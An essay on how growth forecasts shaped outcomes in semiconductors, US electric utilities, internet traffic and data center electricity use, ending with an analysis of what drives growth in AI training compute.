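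The estimated rise in research effort depends on whose research is counted. Weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise, while a broader measure gives 26-fold. Intel's research effort rose about 350-fold, mainly because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Undercounting early spending would exaggerate the rise, and Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including firms that have since disappeared.

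The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort by nearly 7% a year to keep chip density doubling at the same rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that this should not be a surprise. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, so the latest doubling added far more than the first, and there is no reason to expect a fixed amount of effort to produce a fixed percentage gain. That is a fair criticism of growth models that assume constant research productivity, but the industry still had to fund the extra research. It could afford to because its market was also growing. Spencer and Seidel put the growth in semiconductor sales at more than 15% a year over several decades.

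### Did the law fulfill itself?

Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that scholars treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory and hardly investigated its causes. Mollick investigated them and called the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but some of his evidence suggests otherwise. Speaking of 1975, Moore told him, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". If so, chips had improved exponentially for more than 15 years before the forecast could have guided anyone.

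By Mollick's account, competition kept the industry on pace. In the 1970s a few American companies made most memory chips, and if they were late, the whole generation of chips was late. Japan's government and five electronics companies ran a joint research program from 1976 to 1979. For the next memory chip, the 64-kilobit, American companies tried ambitious new techniques and ran into delays, while Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world market for such chips. After that, any company that fell behind Moore's law risked losing its customers, whether or not it believed in the law.

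Physics and economics would probably have produced steady improvement anyway. Smaller transistors were cheaper and, until about 2004, faster. Cheaper chips led to better computers, which engineers used to design the next chips. Farmer and Lafond found that costs fell along fairly steady trends in many other technologies, so exponential progress evidently does not require a published law. However, Flamm knew of no other global high-tech industry that coordinated its manufacturing plans in as much detail as the semiconductor industry. In *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry*, Schaller (2001) takes a middle position, treating the roadmap as one important element in a broader industrial arrangement.

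Biggs asks what would have happened if people had held a different belief, and the answer varies across the record. Transistors would still have shrunk without any shared forecast. They might have shrunk more slowly in the late 1990s without SEMATECH's push for two-year nodes, though Intel's catch-up and foreign competition make the size of that effect uncertain. The engineers who forecast ever-faster clocks had the same committees and suppliers as those who forecast smaller transistors, but heat limited clock speeds regardless of what anyone believed.

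Intel's slowdown after 2014 is further evidence that Moore's law was not purely self-fulfilling. Intel had advertised a two-year schedule and stood to lose customers by missing it, yet it fell about three years behind. Competition had not eased, and by early 2017 TSMC was reportedly making chips for Apple on a process it called 10 nanometers.

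## What happened when electric utilities extrapolated steady growth?

Growth in American electricity demand slowed much more abruptly than Moore's law did. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), a study for Congress, reports that demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Utilities had ordered power plants for the first rate, at which demand doubles in about ten years, but at the second rate doubling takes about 27 years.

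### How building ahead fed demand

Growth before 1973 was less steady than planners supposed. Electricity sales grew 9.86% a year in the 1950s, according to *Demand Growth and the New Normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012), but growth was already slowing in the 1960s. Even so, utilities' generating capacity rose from 102,000 megawatts in 1955 to 480,000 in 1975 (*Nuclear Power*, Invention & Technology), or about 8% a year.

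Utilities had to build ahead of demand because the law required them to serve every customer in their area, and large plants took years to build. Nuclear plants could take a decade or more. For example, a utility with 1,000 megawatts of demand that expected 7.1% annual growth would order about 986 megawatts of new capacity to cover the next ten years. If demand then grew 2.6% a year, it would need only about 293 megawatts.

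The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) reports that forecasts of about 7% or more annual growth led utilities to plan construction that would roughly double their capacity in ten years. A forecast of 3% would have called for about a third as much new capacity. The growth rate therefore affected these plans far more than it affected OpenAI's decision to take investors.

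Building ahead of demand also helped the forecast come true. *Fifteen years later* (Hirsh, 2013), a postscript to Hirsh's history of the industry, describes a "utility consensus" that formed in the early 1900s among power companies, politicians, investors, engineers and customers. States gave each company a monopoly and regulated it. Protected from competitors, companies could build ever larger plants, which produced each unit of electricity more cheaply. Prices fell, customers used more, and the extra sales justified the next, larger plant. Companies also promoted electricity use with slogans such as "Live Better Electrically" and medallions for all-electric homes.

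It is hard to say how much of the growth this cycle caused. Electricity use grew about twice as fast as the economy in the 1960s, while incomes rose and air conditioning spread, so demand would have grown a good deal without any advertising. But falling prices helped people afford air conditioning, and prices fell partly because utilities trusted the forecast enough to build on a large scale.

Some forecasts were written to promote a technology. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range energy forecasts, describes a 1962 report by the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then promoted nuclear power. The Commission argued for nuclear plants by extending the historic growth of electricity demand and adding optimistic estimates of nuclear costs. Utilities partly subsidized the early orders that followed.

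### What a time trend leaves out

The cycle began to fail before the oil crisis. In the late 1960s, conventional power plants stopped improving. Hirsh calls this "technological stasis" and blames it on both hardware problems and the behavior of executives, engineers and manufacturers. Utilities could no longer offset rising costs by building bigger and better plants.

Then costs rose sharply. According to the Energy Information Administration, fuel accounted for 15% of utilities' operating revenue in 1967 and 33% in 1979. New bonds from utilities with an A credit rating paid 4.7% interest in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980. Nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much, after adjusting for inflation, as those finished in 1971. The real price of electricity, which had fallen for twenty years, rose about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in all.

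Customers responded at once by using less electricity. *Staff analysis of electric utility energy savings, December 1973 through June 1974* found that generation in those seven months was 7% below forecast, and attributed more than half of the gap to conservation measures. Total consumption fell in 1974 and again in 1982.

A simple model shows what a time trend misses. Demand growth depends roughly on

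g = a × y + e × p

where g is the yearly growth of demand, y the growth of the economy, p the yearly change in the real price, and a and e the strength of customers' response to each. The value of e is negative, because people buy less when prices rise. Take e = −0.5 as an illustration. If prices fall 2% a year, the price term adds one percentage point to growth. If they rise 4% a year, it subtracts two. That swing alone would cut growth by three points, against the 4.5 points by which growth actually fell.

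In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand with trend lines that did not include the economy or the price of electricity. They therefore also left out fuel costs, interest rates and the end of efficiency gains, which affect demand mainly through price. Because the slope of the lines reflected twenty years of falling prices, utilities that extended them were assuming that prices would keep falling, usually without writing that down.

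Building for 7% growth lowered a utility's prices in the 1960s and helped demand catch up, but in the 1970s it raised prices and pushed demand further below the forecast. In a talk transcribed by Brookings (2016), the physicist Amory Lovins recalled arguing in a 1976 article that the new energy supplies planners wanted were so expensive that prices would have to rise, and that customers would then buy too little to pay for them. This is close to the self-defeating prophecy in Merton's footnote, though the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed would have reduced demand anyway.

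### Nine lower forecasts in a row

Utilities report their projections to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that guards against blackouts. NERC adds them up and publishes a ten-year forecast. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that the projections published since 1974 had all proved too high and that each year's forecast had a lower growth rate than the last. Drawn on one graph, the forecasts spread out like the ribs of a fan.

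The Energy Information Administration lists forecasts for nine regions. The table averages them, counting large and small regions equally. For comparison, the last column gives average growth over the previous ten years, calculated using 7.1% for each year through 1973 and 2.6% for each year after that.

| Forecast made in | Years covered | Forecast yearly growth in summer peak demand | Average growth over the past ten years |
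|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1974–1979 | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1974 | 1975–1980 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 1975 | 1976–1985 | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| 1976 | 1977–1986 | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 1977 | 1978–1987 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 1978 | 1979–1988 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 1979 | 1980–1989 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 1980 | 1981–1990 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 1981 | 1982–1991 | 2.9% | 3.5% |

From 1974 to 1979 the two columns stay within about half a point of each other. Utilities may not have calculated their forecasts this way, but a habit of averaging over a long period would be enough to explain why they took so long to revise the forecasts. Their forecasts dropped clearly below the average only after the second oil shock, in 1979. Similarly, Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales in January 2026 lagged behind a slowdown because its fitting window still included 2023.

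Utilities had better reasons than habit for being slow to revise their forecasts. Nobody could tell in 1975 whether slow growth was a new norm or the effect of a recession, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that utilities at first treated it as an anomaly. Demand also responds slowly to price. A household can switch off lights as soon as its bill rises, but it buys a more efficient refrigerator only when the old one fails, so the price rises of 1974 were still reducing growth years later. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes the errors to a weaker economy than utilities expected. It adds that utilities either did not expect high prices to last or underestimated customers' sensitivity to them.

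Utilities also had motives to keep their forecasts high, because lowering a forecast weakened the case for plants already under construction. According to the publisher's summary of an earlier book by Hirsh, most managers did not recognize, or did not want to believe, how seriously their technology had stalled, and concentrated on finance and public relations.

Utilities cut reactor orders much faster than they lowered their demand forecasts, so by 1975 the published growth rate was a poor guide to what they were willing to buy. They ordered 28 reactors in 1974, after the embargo began, and only four in 1975, although their forecast that year still implied that peak demand would rise by almost 90% in ten years. They had about 217,000 megawatts of reactors on order by the end of 1974 and were struggling to raise money, so they could stop ordering without giving up the forecast.

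High forecasts also remained useful to people who wanted more plants. *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project* (1984), a review by congressional auditors at GAO, examined the department's claim that utilities needed to build many large plants. The department had assumed 3% annual growth, although its own model gave 2.49% as the most likely rate. The difference added more than 80,000 megawatts to its forecast.

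### Who paid for the cancelled plants

Utilities finished many plants they did not yet need. From 1973 to 1982, capacity grew by almost 50% while demand grew by about 26%. The reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% to a high of 37%. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. They also cancelled 39 coal and other fossil-fuel plants.

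Utilities cited lower demand forecasts as a reason for canceling 52 of the 100 reactors, lack of finance for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 38. Many gave more than one reason, and the Energy Information Administration warns against using the counts to judge which reasons mattered most. It also points out that a lower forecast does not always justify canceling a reactor. In a region that burned a lot of oil, a new reactor could pay for itself by replacing expensive fuel even if demand did not grow.

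The clearest evidence that the forecasts mattered comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government. It had no trouble raising money, so financing problems don't explain its decisions. In 1983 it could not justify finishing at least four reactors because its revised forecasts had pushed the need for them so far into the future.

Regulators decided who would bear privately owned utilities' losses on cancelled plants. Most often they let a utility recover its spending from customers over about ten years, but without any profit on the money still owed. The Energy Information Administration estimated that in a typical case investors bore about 28% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%. Taxpayers paid so much because a utility could deduct the whole loss from its taxable income in the year it cancelled the plant. Customers and taxpayers had little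 or no say in planning the plants.

A publicly owned utility has no shareholders to absorb a loss, so either its customers pay or its lenders go unpaid. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of local public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five reactors. In 1982 it cancelled two, units 4 and 5, for which it had sold $2.25 billion of bonds. Washington voters had tried to require customers' approval for new bonds, but a federal appeals court struck down the measure for interfering with existing contracts.

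Eighty-eight utilities had signed contracts to pay for units 4 and 5 whether or not they ever produced power. In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to make that promise. The Supply System defaulted in July, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders, rather than customers, took the loss and recovered only part of it through lawsuits. Three months before the default, the Energy Information Administration had written that a public utility's only alternative to charging its customers was a default, which could be "potentially disastrous" for its future borrowing.

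### Why most energy forecasts ran high

Forecasts of total American energy use were also too high. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of forecasts for 2000, most of them from the 1970s, with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The government's last official forecast before the embargo, made in 1972, was 201 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), but actual use was 103. The forecast assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Actual growth was a little over 1% a year, and over 28 years that difference compounded to a factor of two. A 1975 revision lowered the forecast only to 172 exajoules.

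Chauncey Starr, who led the utilities' research institute, observed that the share of the nation's energy used to generate electricity had grown 2.6% a year for decades. He projected that it would reach about 50% in 2000, but the actual share was 33%. The trend could not have continued indefinitely, because by 2027 power plants would have been using all the energy in the country.

Adding prices to forecasting models did not prevent overestimates. A 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Later researchers found that models of this type matched actual energy use only if they assumed prices several times too high. The equations were based on past behavior and could not represent the efficient machines that people would invent because energy had become expensive.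 In a study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, Huss found that statistical models with economic variables did no better than trend lines and judgment. Utilities' choice of method therefore explains less of their error than the conventional account suggests. Huss also found that combining several methods worked better than using any one of them.

A forecast can also be right by accident. In 1963 Hans Landsberg and his colleagues at the think tank Resources for the Future predicted 1980 energy use almost exactly, but only because two errors cancelled out. Growth was faster than they expected in the 1960s and slower after the 1973 oil embargo. Their figure for 2000, 141 exajoules, was more than a third too high. Landsberg later explained these errors himself, though Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely examine their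 old work.

The political scientist William Ascher appraised forecasts in several fields in a 1978 book. Craig and colleagues quote his conclusion that forecasters had "no decent guidelines" for choosing a method in advance, although they could always show afterwards which one would have worked. He expected short-term forecasts to improve, but thought society changed too quickly for long-term ones to do so. Craig and colleagues largely agree, and add that forecasters tend to adopt the outlook of whoever pays them and to understate their uncertainty.

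A few people came closer. Lovins's 1976 scenario, based on engineering calculations of how much energy the country could save, gave almost exactly the right total energy use for 2000. He was arguing for a policy more than predicting, and he was wrong about much else. In his scenario, nuclear power was gone by 2000 and energy use was already falling, but in reality reactors were still running and use was rising. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts, those who favored growth and nuclear power gave the quality of his work an E, the lowest grade, and those who favored conservation gave it an A−. Both groups gave it an A for the attention it attracted and an A or A− for influence.

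The California Energy Commission, a state agency, correctly predicted that electricity demand would grow more slowly by studying what people used power for. Nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley had an air conditioner by the late 1970s, so sales of new ones could no longer drive growth there as they had since the 1960s. The Commission's analysis then contributed to state and later federal efficiency standards, which lowered demand further and led utilities to cancel planned plants. The forecast therefore helped make itself come true, as forecasts of fast growth had before 1973.

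## How have forecasts of computing's electricity use fared?

Since the late 1990s, analysts have tried to forecast how much electricity computers will need, and they have erred in both directions. The best-known forecast, from 1999, was far too high. In the mid-2010s, careful researchers expected almost no growth, just before AI hardware began to push demand up.

### Half the grid by 2009

In May 1999 Forbes magazine published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by its columnist Peter Huber and the energy consultant Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article along with the long email argument it started. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, about 8% of American electricity. Including computers that were not online, and the power needed to make them, raised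 the share to about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

Computing's share of electricity use would have had to grow 14% a year to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years. Huber and Mills put growth in total demand at about 3% a year, so computing's own use would have had to double roughly every four years. They didn't calculate that rate in their article. Instead, they cited rising computer sales, internet traffic that was supposedly doubling every three months, and a semiconductor industry projection that the power of a leading chip would rise from 90 to 175 watts in about a decade. But the projection also gave the later chip 67 times as many transistors, so it implied that chips were quickly becoming more efficient.

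Mills wrote the underlying study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. The Environmental Protection Agency, which promoted efficient office equipment, asked researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) to check the study. In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through Mills's estimate item by item and cut it by a factor of eight.

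| Item | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley Lab (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | About 19 kilowatts each with cooling, instead of 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | One server hosts several sites and draws less power |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Calculated from minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, instead of 1,000 |
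| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, and fewer hours online |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Most draw well under one kilowatt |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | At most 300 kilowatt-hours per PC, instead of 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The largest correction to Mills's estimate was for mainframes. He assumed that a typical mainframe drew 125 kilowatts, plus as much again for cooling. Berkeley Lab's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kilowatts. A current IBM mainframe probably drew about 3.2 kilowatts, which the Berkeley Lab team quadrupled to allow for attached equipment and then raised by half for cooling.

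Some of the corrections were guesses too, such as five websites per server. But the team often chose figures that favored Mills, such as 200 watts for a PC that it thought used less, and doubling all its estimates would still give only a quarter of his total. The team itself raised a better objection, that nobody can say what part of an office computer's electricity is "associated with the internet".

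Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, counted all office, telephone and network equipment, including the electricity used to make it, and arrived at about 3% of American electricity use, against Mills's 13%. Mills had defended his figures to Congress that February by pointing to the trillion dollars of computer hardware sold in three years and to a large official category of "other" commercial electricity use. Koomey replied that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting adjustment. He also noted that growth in electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year in 1985–1995 to 2.1% afterwards, when an internet that used a lot of electricity should have sped it up.

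The 1999 memo did not assess Mills's growth forecast, but the two sets of figures make it possible to separate his errors. Had computing's share grown as fast as he expected from the correct 3%, it would have reached about 11.5% by 2009, so his starting point inflated the forecast more than fourfold. His growth rate was also wrong. In slides for a meeting, NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials, compared the forecast of half the grid with the share that data centers actually used in 2010, about 2%. PCs and other equipment outside data centers would add to that share, but not nearly enough to make the forecast correct.

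### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The claim about internet traffic did more damage. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.6x a year. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces the figure to a white paper based partly on data through 1996 from WorldCom, a telecommunications company that owned one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join networks.

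The claim was nearly right for the two years before that. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimate that American backbone traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling every 112 days as the web first reached the public. Traffic had roughly doubled each year before then, and it returned to that rate in 1997. By the end of 2000 it was between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month. Doubling every 100 days from December 1996 would have brought it to more than 37 million, at least a thousand times the actual traffic.

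Readers could have known early that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that it was growing about 100% a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* later checked the faster rate with simple arithmetic. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, by 2000 it would have reached 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most of those users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

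Part of the confusion was over what was growing. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explains that WorldCom's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network. Listeners thought they meant everybody's traffic.

The false rate was useful to companies that wanted capital. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3 Communications, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of optical fiber could not meet demand within the next few years. Given his premise, he was right. At the end of 1997 the internet took up about 10% of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks, private company lines 45% and telephone calls 45%. These were growing about 100%, 40% and 10% a year respectively, so over four years total demand should have multiplied by

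0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

If internet traffic had grown 12.6x a year instead, the first term alone would have come to about 2,500.

In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that demand grew about fourfold from 1997 to 2001, as the calculation predicts. Over the same years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fiber fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colors of light down one fiber raised each fiber's potential capacity about a hundredfold, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. That was a fifth of the growth in traffic that Crowe expected, but about 125 times the growth that occurred. Most of the excess came from the better equipment, since the new fiber alone would roughly have matched the growth in demand.

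People in the industry disputed how bad the fiber surplus was. In 2001 the Deseret News reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fiber, and that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* recounts fiber makers' objection that such figures were misleading. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass, so a sensible carrier lays many spare strands at once and leaves them unused. Prices are better evidence of the surplus. Light Reading cites the research firm TeleGeography's finding that the cost of leasing long-distance lines had fallen by an average of 70% in two years.

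Suppliers, lenders and shareholders took the losses, while customers of the networks got cheap bandwidth. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that the equipment maker JDS Uniphase lost $56 billion in one year, and that Corning, the largest fiber manufacturer, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 people.

A British example casts doubt on the belief, also common in the industry, that new capacity would create its own traffic, which would have made the forecast self-fulfilling. In May 1998 JANET, the UK's academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that users were quickly filling it. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

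### Why data centers used no more power for a decade

US data centers used about 61 TWh of electricity in 2006 and, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a Berkeley Lab study requested by Congress, about 60 TWh in 2016. Their use had roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005 and seemed set to keep climbing. If it had doubled every five years after 2006, it would have reached 244 TWh in 2016.

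The same thing happened worldwide. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) summarizes a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues, who found that data centers used only about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, around 205 TWh, or 1% of the world's total. The amount of computing they did rose about 6.5-fold, so the energy used per unit of computing must have fallen by 84%, or about a fifth every year.

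Analysts who forecast rapid growth usually multiplied the energy used per unit of data by expected traffic. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, calls this a common error, partly because the power network equipment uses depends on its ports and their speed, regardless of how much data passes through. The Berkeley Lab team instead works "bottom-up". It estimates how many servers of each type are running, multiplies by the power each draws, and adds cooling and other overheads.

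Better chips were only part of the explanation. Companies moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centers, which kept machines busier. Servers use substantial power even when idle, so one busy machine uses less than several mostly idle ones. The cloud sites also cooled their equipment more efficiently. If a server room uses one unit of power for cooling and other overheads for every unit its computers use, and a cloud site uses 0.2, moving the work cuts electricity use by 40% even with identical computers. After that, eliminating overheads entirely would save only another 17%.

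Electricity use therefore stayed flat partly because of efficiency gains that operators could make only once. The 2016 edition of the Berkeley Lab study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, projected about 73 TWh for 2020 on current trends, but use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018. By 2017 there were enough AI servers with graphics processors to raise the total, which reached 176 TWh, or 4.4% of American electricity, in 2023. The researchers, who had been right about Mills, had good data and a sound method, but they missed this growth because they could not foresee the new kind of server.

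The upturn also didn't show in national electricity totals. The Berkeley Lab percentages imply that the United States used about 4,000 TWh in both 2018 and 2023, even though data centers' annual use grew by 100 TWh over that period. Koomey's check against overall electricity sales worked in 2000 because Mills's claim was so large. The same check would have missed the real growth twenty years later.

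### Forecasts for the rest of the decade

Berkeley Lab projects that American data centers will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. That implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. The low and high cases differ in how many AI processors manufacturers ship, how hard operators run them and how they cool them. If data centers use half their capacity on average, they would need 74 to 132 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Shehabi and colleagues regard such projections as reliable for only a few years, because shipments already under contract are of little help in predicting which machines will follow.

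Other forecasters measure different things, so their numbers are easy to misuse. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, counts data centers worldwide and at first included cryptocurrency. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up utilities' and grid operators' forecasts of peak demand from all customers. Boston Consulting Group forecast data centers' share of American electricity.

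| Forecaster | Date | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | 2023 | 2.5% of US electricity | 7.5% by 2030 |
| International Energy Agency | January 2024 | 460 TWh worldwide in 2022, with cryptocurrency | 620–1,050 TWh in 2026 |
| Shehabi and colleagues | December 2024 | 176 TWh in the US in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |
| International Energy Agency | April 2025 | 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, without cryptocurrency | About 945 TWh in 2030 |
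| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | Current US peak demand | 166 GW higher within five years |

Forecasts can differ widely just because they start from different estimates. Boston Consulting Group expected data centers' share of US electricity use to triple from 2.5% to 7.5%. Berkeley Lab estimated that the share was already 4.4% in 2023, and tripling that would give about 13%.

The agency's January 2024 forecast is the first of these to come due. The total for 2026 is not yet available, but the agency's later figures allow a rough comparison. Growth at a constant rate from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030 would give about 545 TWh in 2026. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* gives 100 to 150 TWh for cryptocurrency in 2022. If that has not changed much, adding it brings the 2026 total to between 645 and 695 TWh, near the bottom of the 2024 forecast's range. The top of that range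 is 1.7 times the bottom, which makes it hard to miss over two years but too wide for a utility to rely on when ordering a power plant.

Others now share Mills's expectation of rapid growth. In *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025), he told a House committee that credible forecasts showed new data centers needing 70 to 130 GW more capacity than planners had expected, within about five years. Berkeley Lab's range of 74 to 132 GW is similar, but it covers the demand of all data centers, not just the addition. Mills also argued that efficiency increases electricity use because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. The 2010s are a counterexample, since efficiency gains kept pace with far greater use for most of a decade.

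### One data center, four forecasts

Load forecasts can also be too high because several utilities count the same project. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500-megawatt data center and asks four utilities for a connection because it does not yet know which can supply power soonest. Each utility thinks it has an even chance of winning the project and adds 250 megawatts to its forecast. Together they forecast 1,000 megawatts for a project that will use at most 500. Each utility's guess may be reasonable, but the guesses cannot all be right, because only one utility can win the project.

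Long waits make this worse, because a developer who fears a queue has more reason to join several. Shehabi and colleagues report that Microsoft raised a version of the problem when it objected that Georgia Power was counting data centers that had not yet chosen the company as their supplier. Microsoft buys a lot of electricity, so it had an interest in keeping the utility from overbuilding, but the objection is sound. Shehabi and colleagues prefer to count equipment partly because a server can be in only one place.

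According to Shehabi and colleagues, financial firms often extrapolate from utilities' load forecasts, which draw on market research. Agreement among the three sources may therefore reflect a single estimate. Grid Strategies judged that the utilities' figures probably overstated data center growth by about 25 GW, compared with what market analysts expected.

Ohio provides some evidence of how many data center requests for power were firm. In July 2025 the state's regulators approved new terms for large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. A customer must pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, whether or not it uses it, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Duplicates and speculation probably explain much of the drop, but some developers with real projects may have moved to states with easier terms.

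An inflated forecast of electricity demand can still come true, at least locally. If a utility builds plants and lines for data centers that never arrive, a developer who can't get enough power elsewhere may use the spare capacity. Regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have a motive to build ahead of demand. But attracting a data center from another region doesn't add to national demand, so it doesn't make the national forecast more accurate.

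In the 1970s, higher electricity prices reduced demand, which hurt utilities that had overbuilt, but this effect is weaker for AI companies. A gigawatt used all year costs about $525 million at an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour. OpenAI was earning roughly $10 billion in annualized revenue per gigawatt in 2025, so doubling the price of power would have taken about another 5% of its revenue. Households and ordinary businesses, which pay for much of the same grid, would cut their use more if prices rose.

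### Who pays if the demand does not arrive

If a utility builds for a data center that closes early, regulators can spread the remaining cost over other customers' bills, as they often did with part of the cost of the reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s and 1980s. Network builders had no captive customers to charge for their mistakes when the fiber boom ended.

Contracts like Ohio's move some of that risk back to the data center. If customers would normally pay off a line in equal yearly amounts over 30 years, twelve years of payments at 85% cover 34% of its cost, leaving out interest. That may be enough to discourage a speculative request, but other customers remain exposed to about two-thirds of the cost if the data center leaves and nobody replaces it. A longer contract or payment in advance would cover more, but would also deter some companies with real plans.

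On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data center construction. CNBC counted 41 of them in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). The votes make load forecasts less certain, because a utility that has counted on a large data center may now find that the town will not let anyone build it. They were not a judgment on the forecasts themselves, since opponents cited air pollution and water use as well as utility bills.

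## Can investment keep the compute trend going?

A forecast of compute growth can help cause the growth it predicts. Investors provide capital because they expect larger models to earn more, and companies spend it on chips and buildings. The companies use the chips to train a larger model, which customers pay to use. The model's training compute becomes a new point on the graph of compute growth, which encourages the next investors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same cycle, but without the graph's effect on investors. In 2019, companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in the paper's dataset. Investment surged after models such as GPT-3 showed commercial promise, and by 2025 companies owned about 80%.

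A training run adds a point to the compute trend once someone has paid for it, which may be years before the revenue arrives. Investment alone can therefore extend the trend for a while. How long depends on what the growth consists of and which parts can continue.

### What the growth is made of

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning large groups of AI chips on one campus. Among those that ranked in the top ten when they started up between 2019 and early 2025, the number of chips grew 1.6x a year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6x. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year. Multiplying the three gives

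1.6 × 1.6 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6x a year

which is less than the 4-5x growth in training compute. Over five years, 3.6x a year multiplies compute about 600-fold and 4.5x about 1,800-fold.

Part of the gap comes from government machines, whose performance grew only 1.9x a year and which seldom train the largest models. Without them, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.7x a year instead of 2.5x. Also accounting for newer chips' faster low-precision arithmetic raises the figure to 3.0x. Multiplied by 1.4, that gives 4.2x, the same growth rate Epoch AI measured for the largest models after 2018, excluding the AlphaGo systems. The match looks more precise than the data allow, because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

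The leading machine's speed grew 2.5x a year, while its hardware cost grew 1.9x and its power draw 2.0x. The growth in speed required the increases in cost and power, so they aren't factors to multiply when calculating that growth.

### How long can a training run last?

Longer runs are the part of the growth most likely to stop soon. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, or it can wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Suppose these improvements make a month of training G times more productive each year. A run that lasts T years and ends on the deadline then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

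T × G^(−T)

which is largest when T = 1/ln G. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that hardware gives 1.35x as much performance per dollar. G is then 4.05, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's own central estimate.

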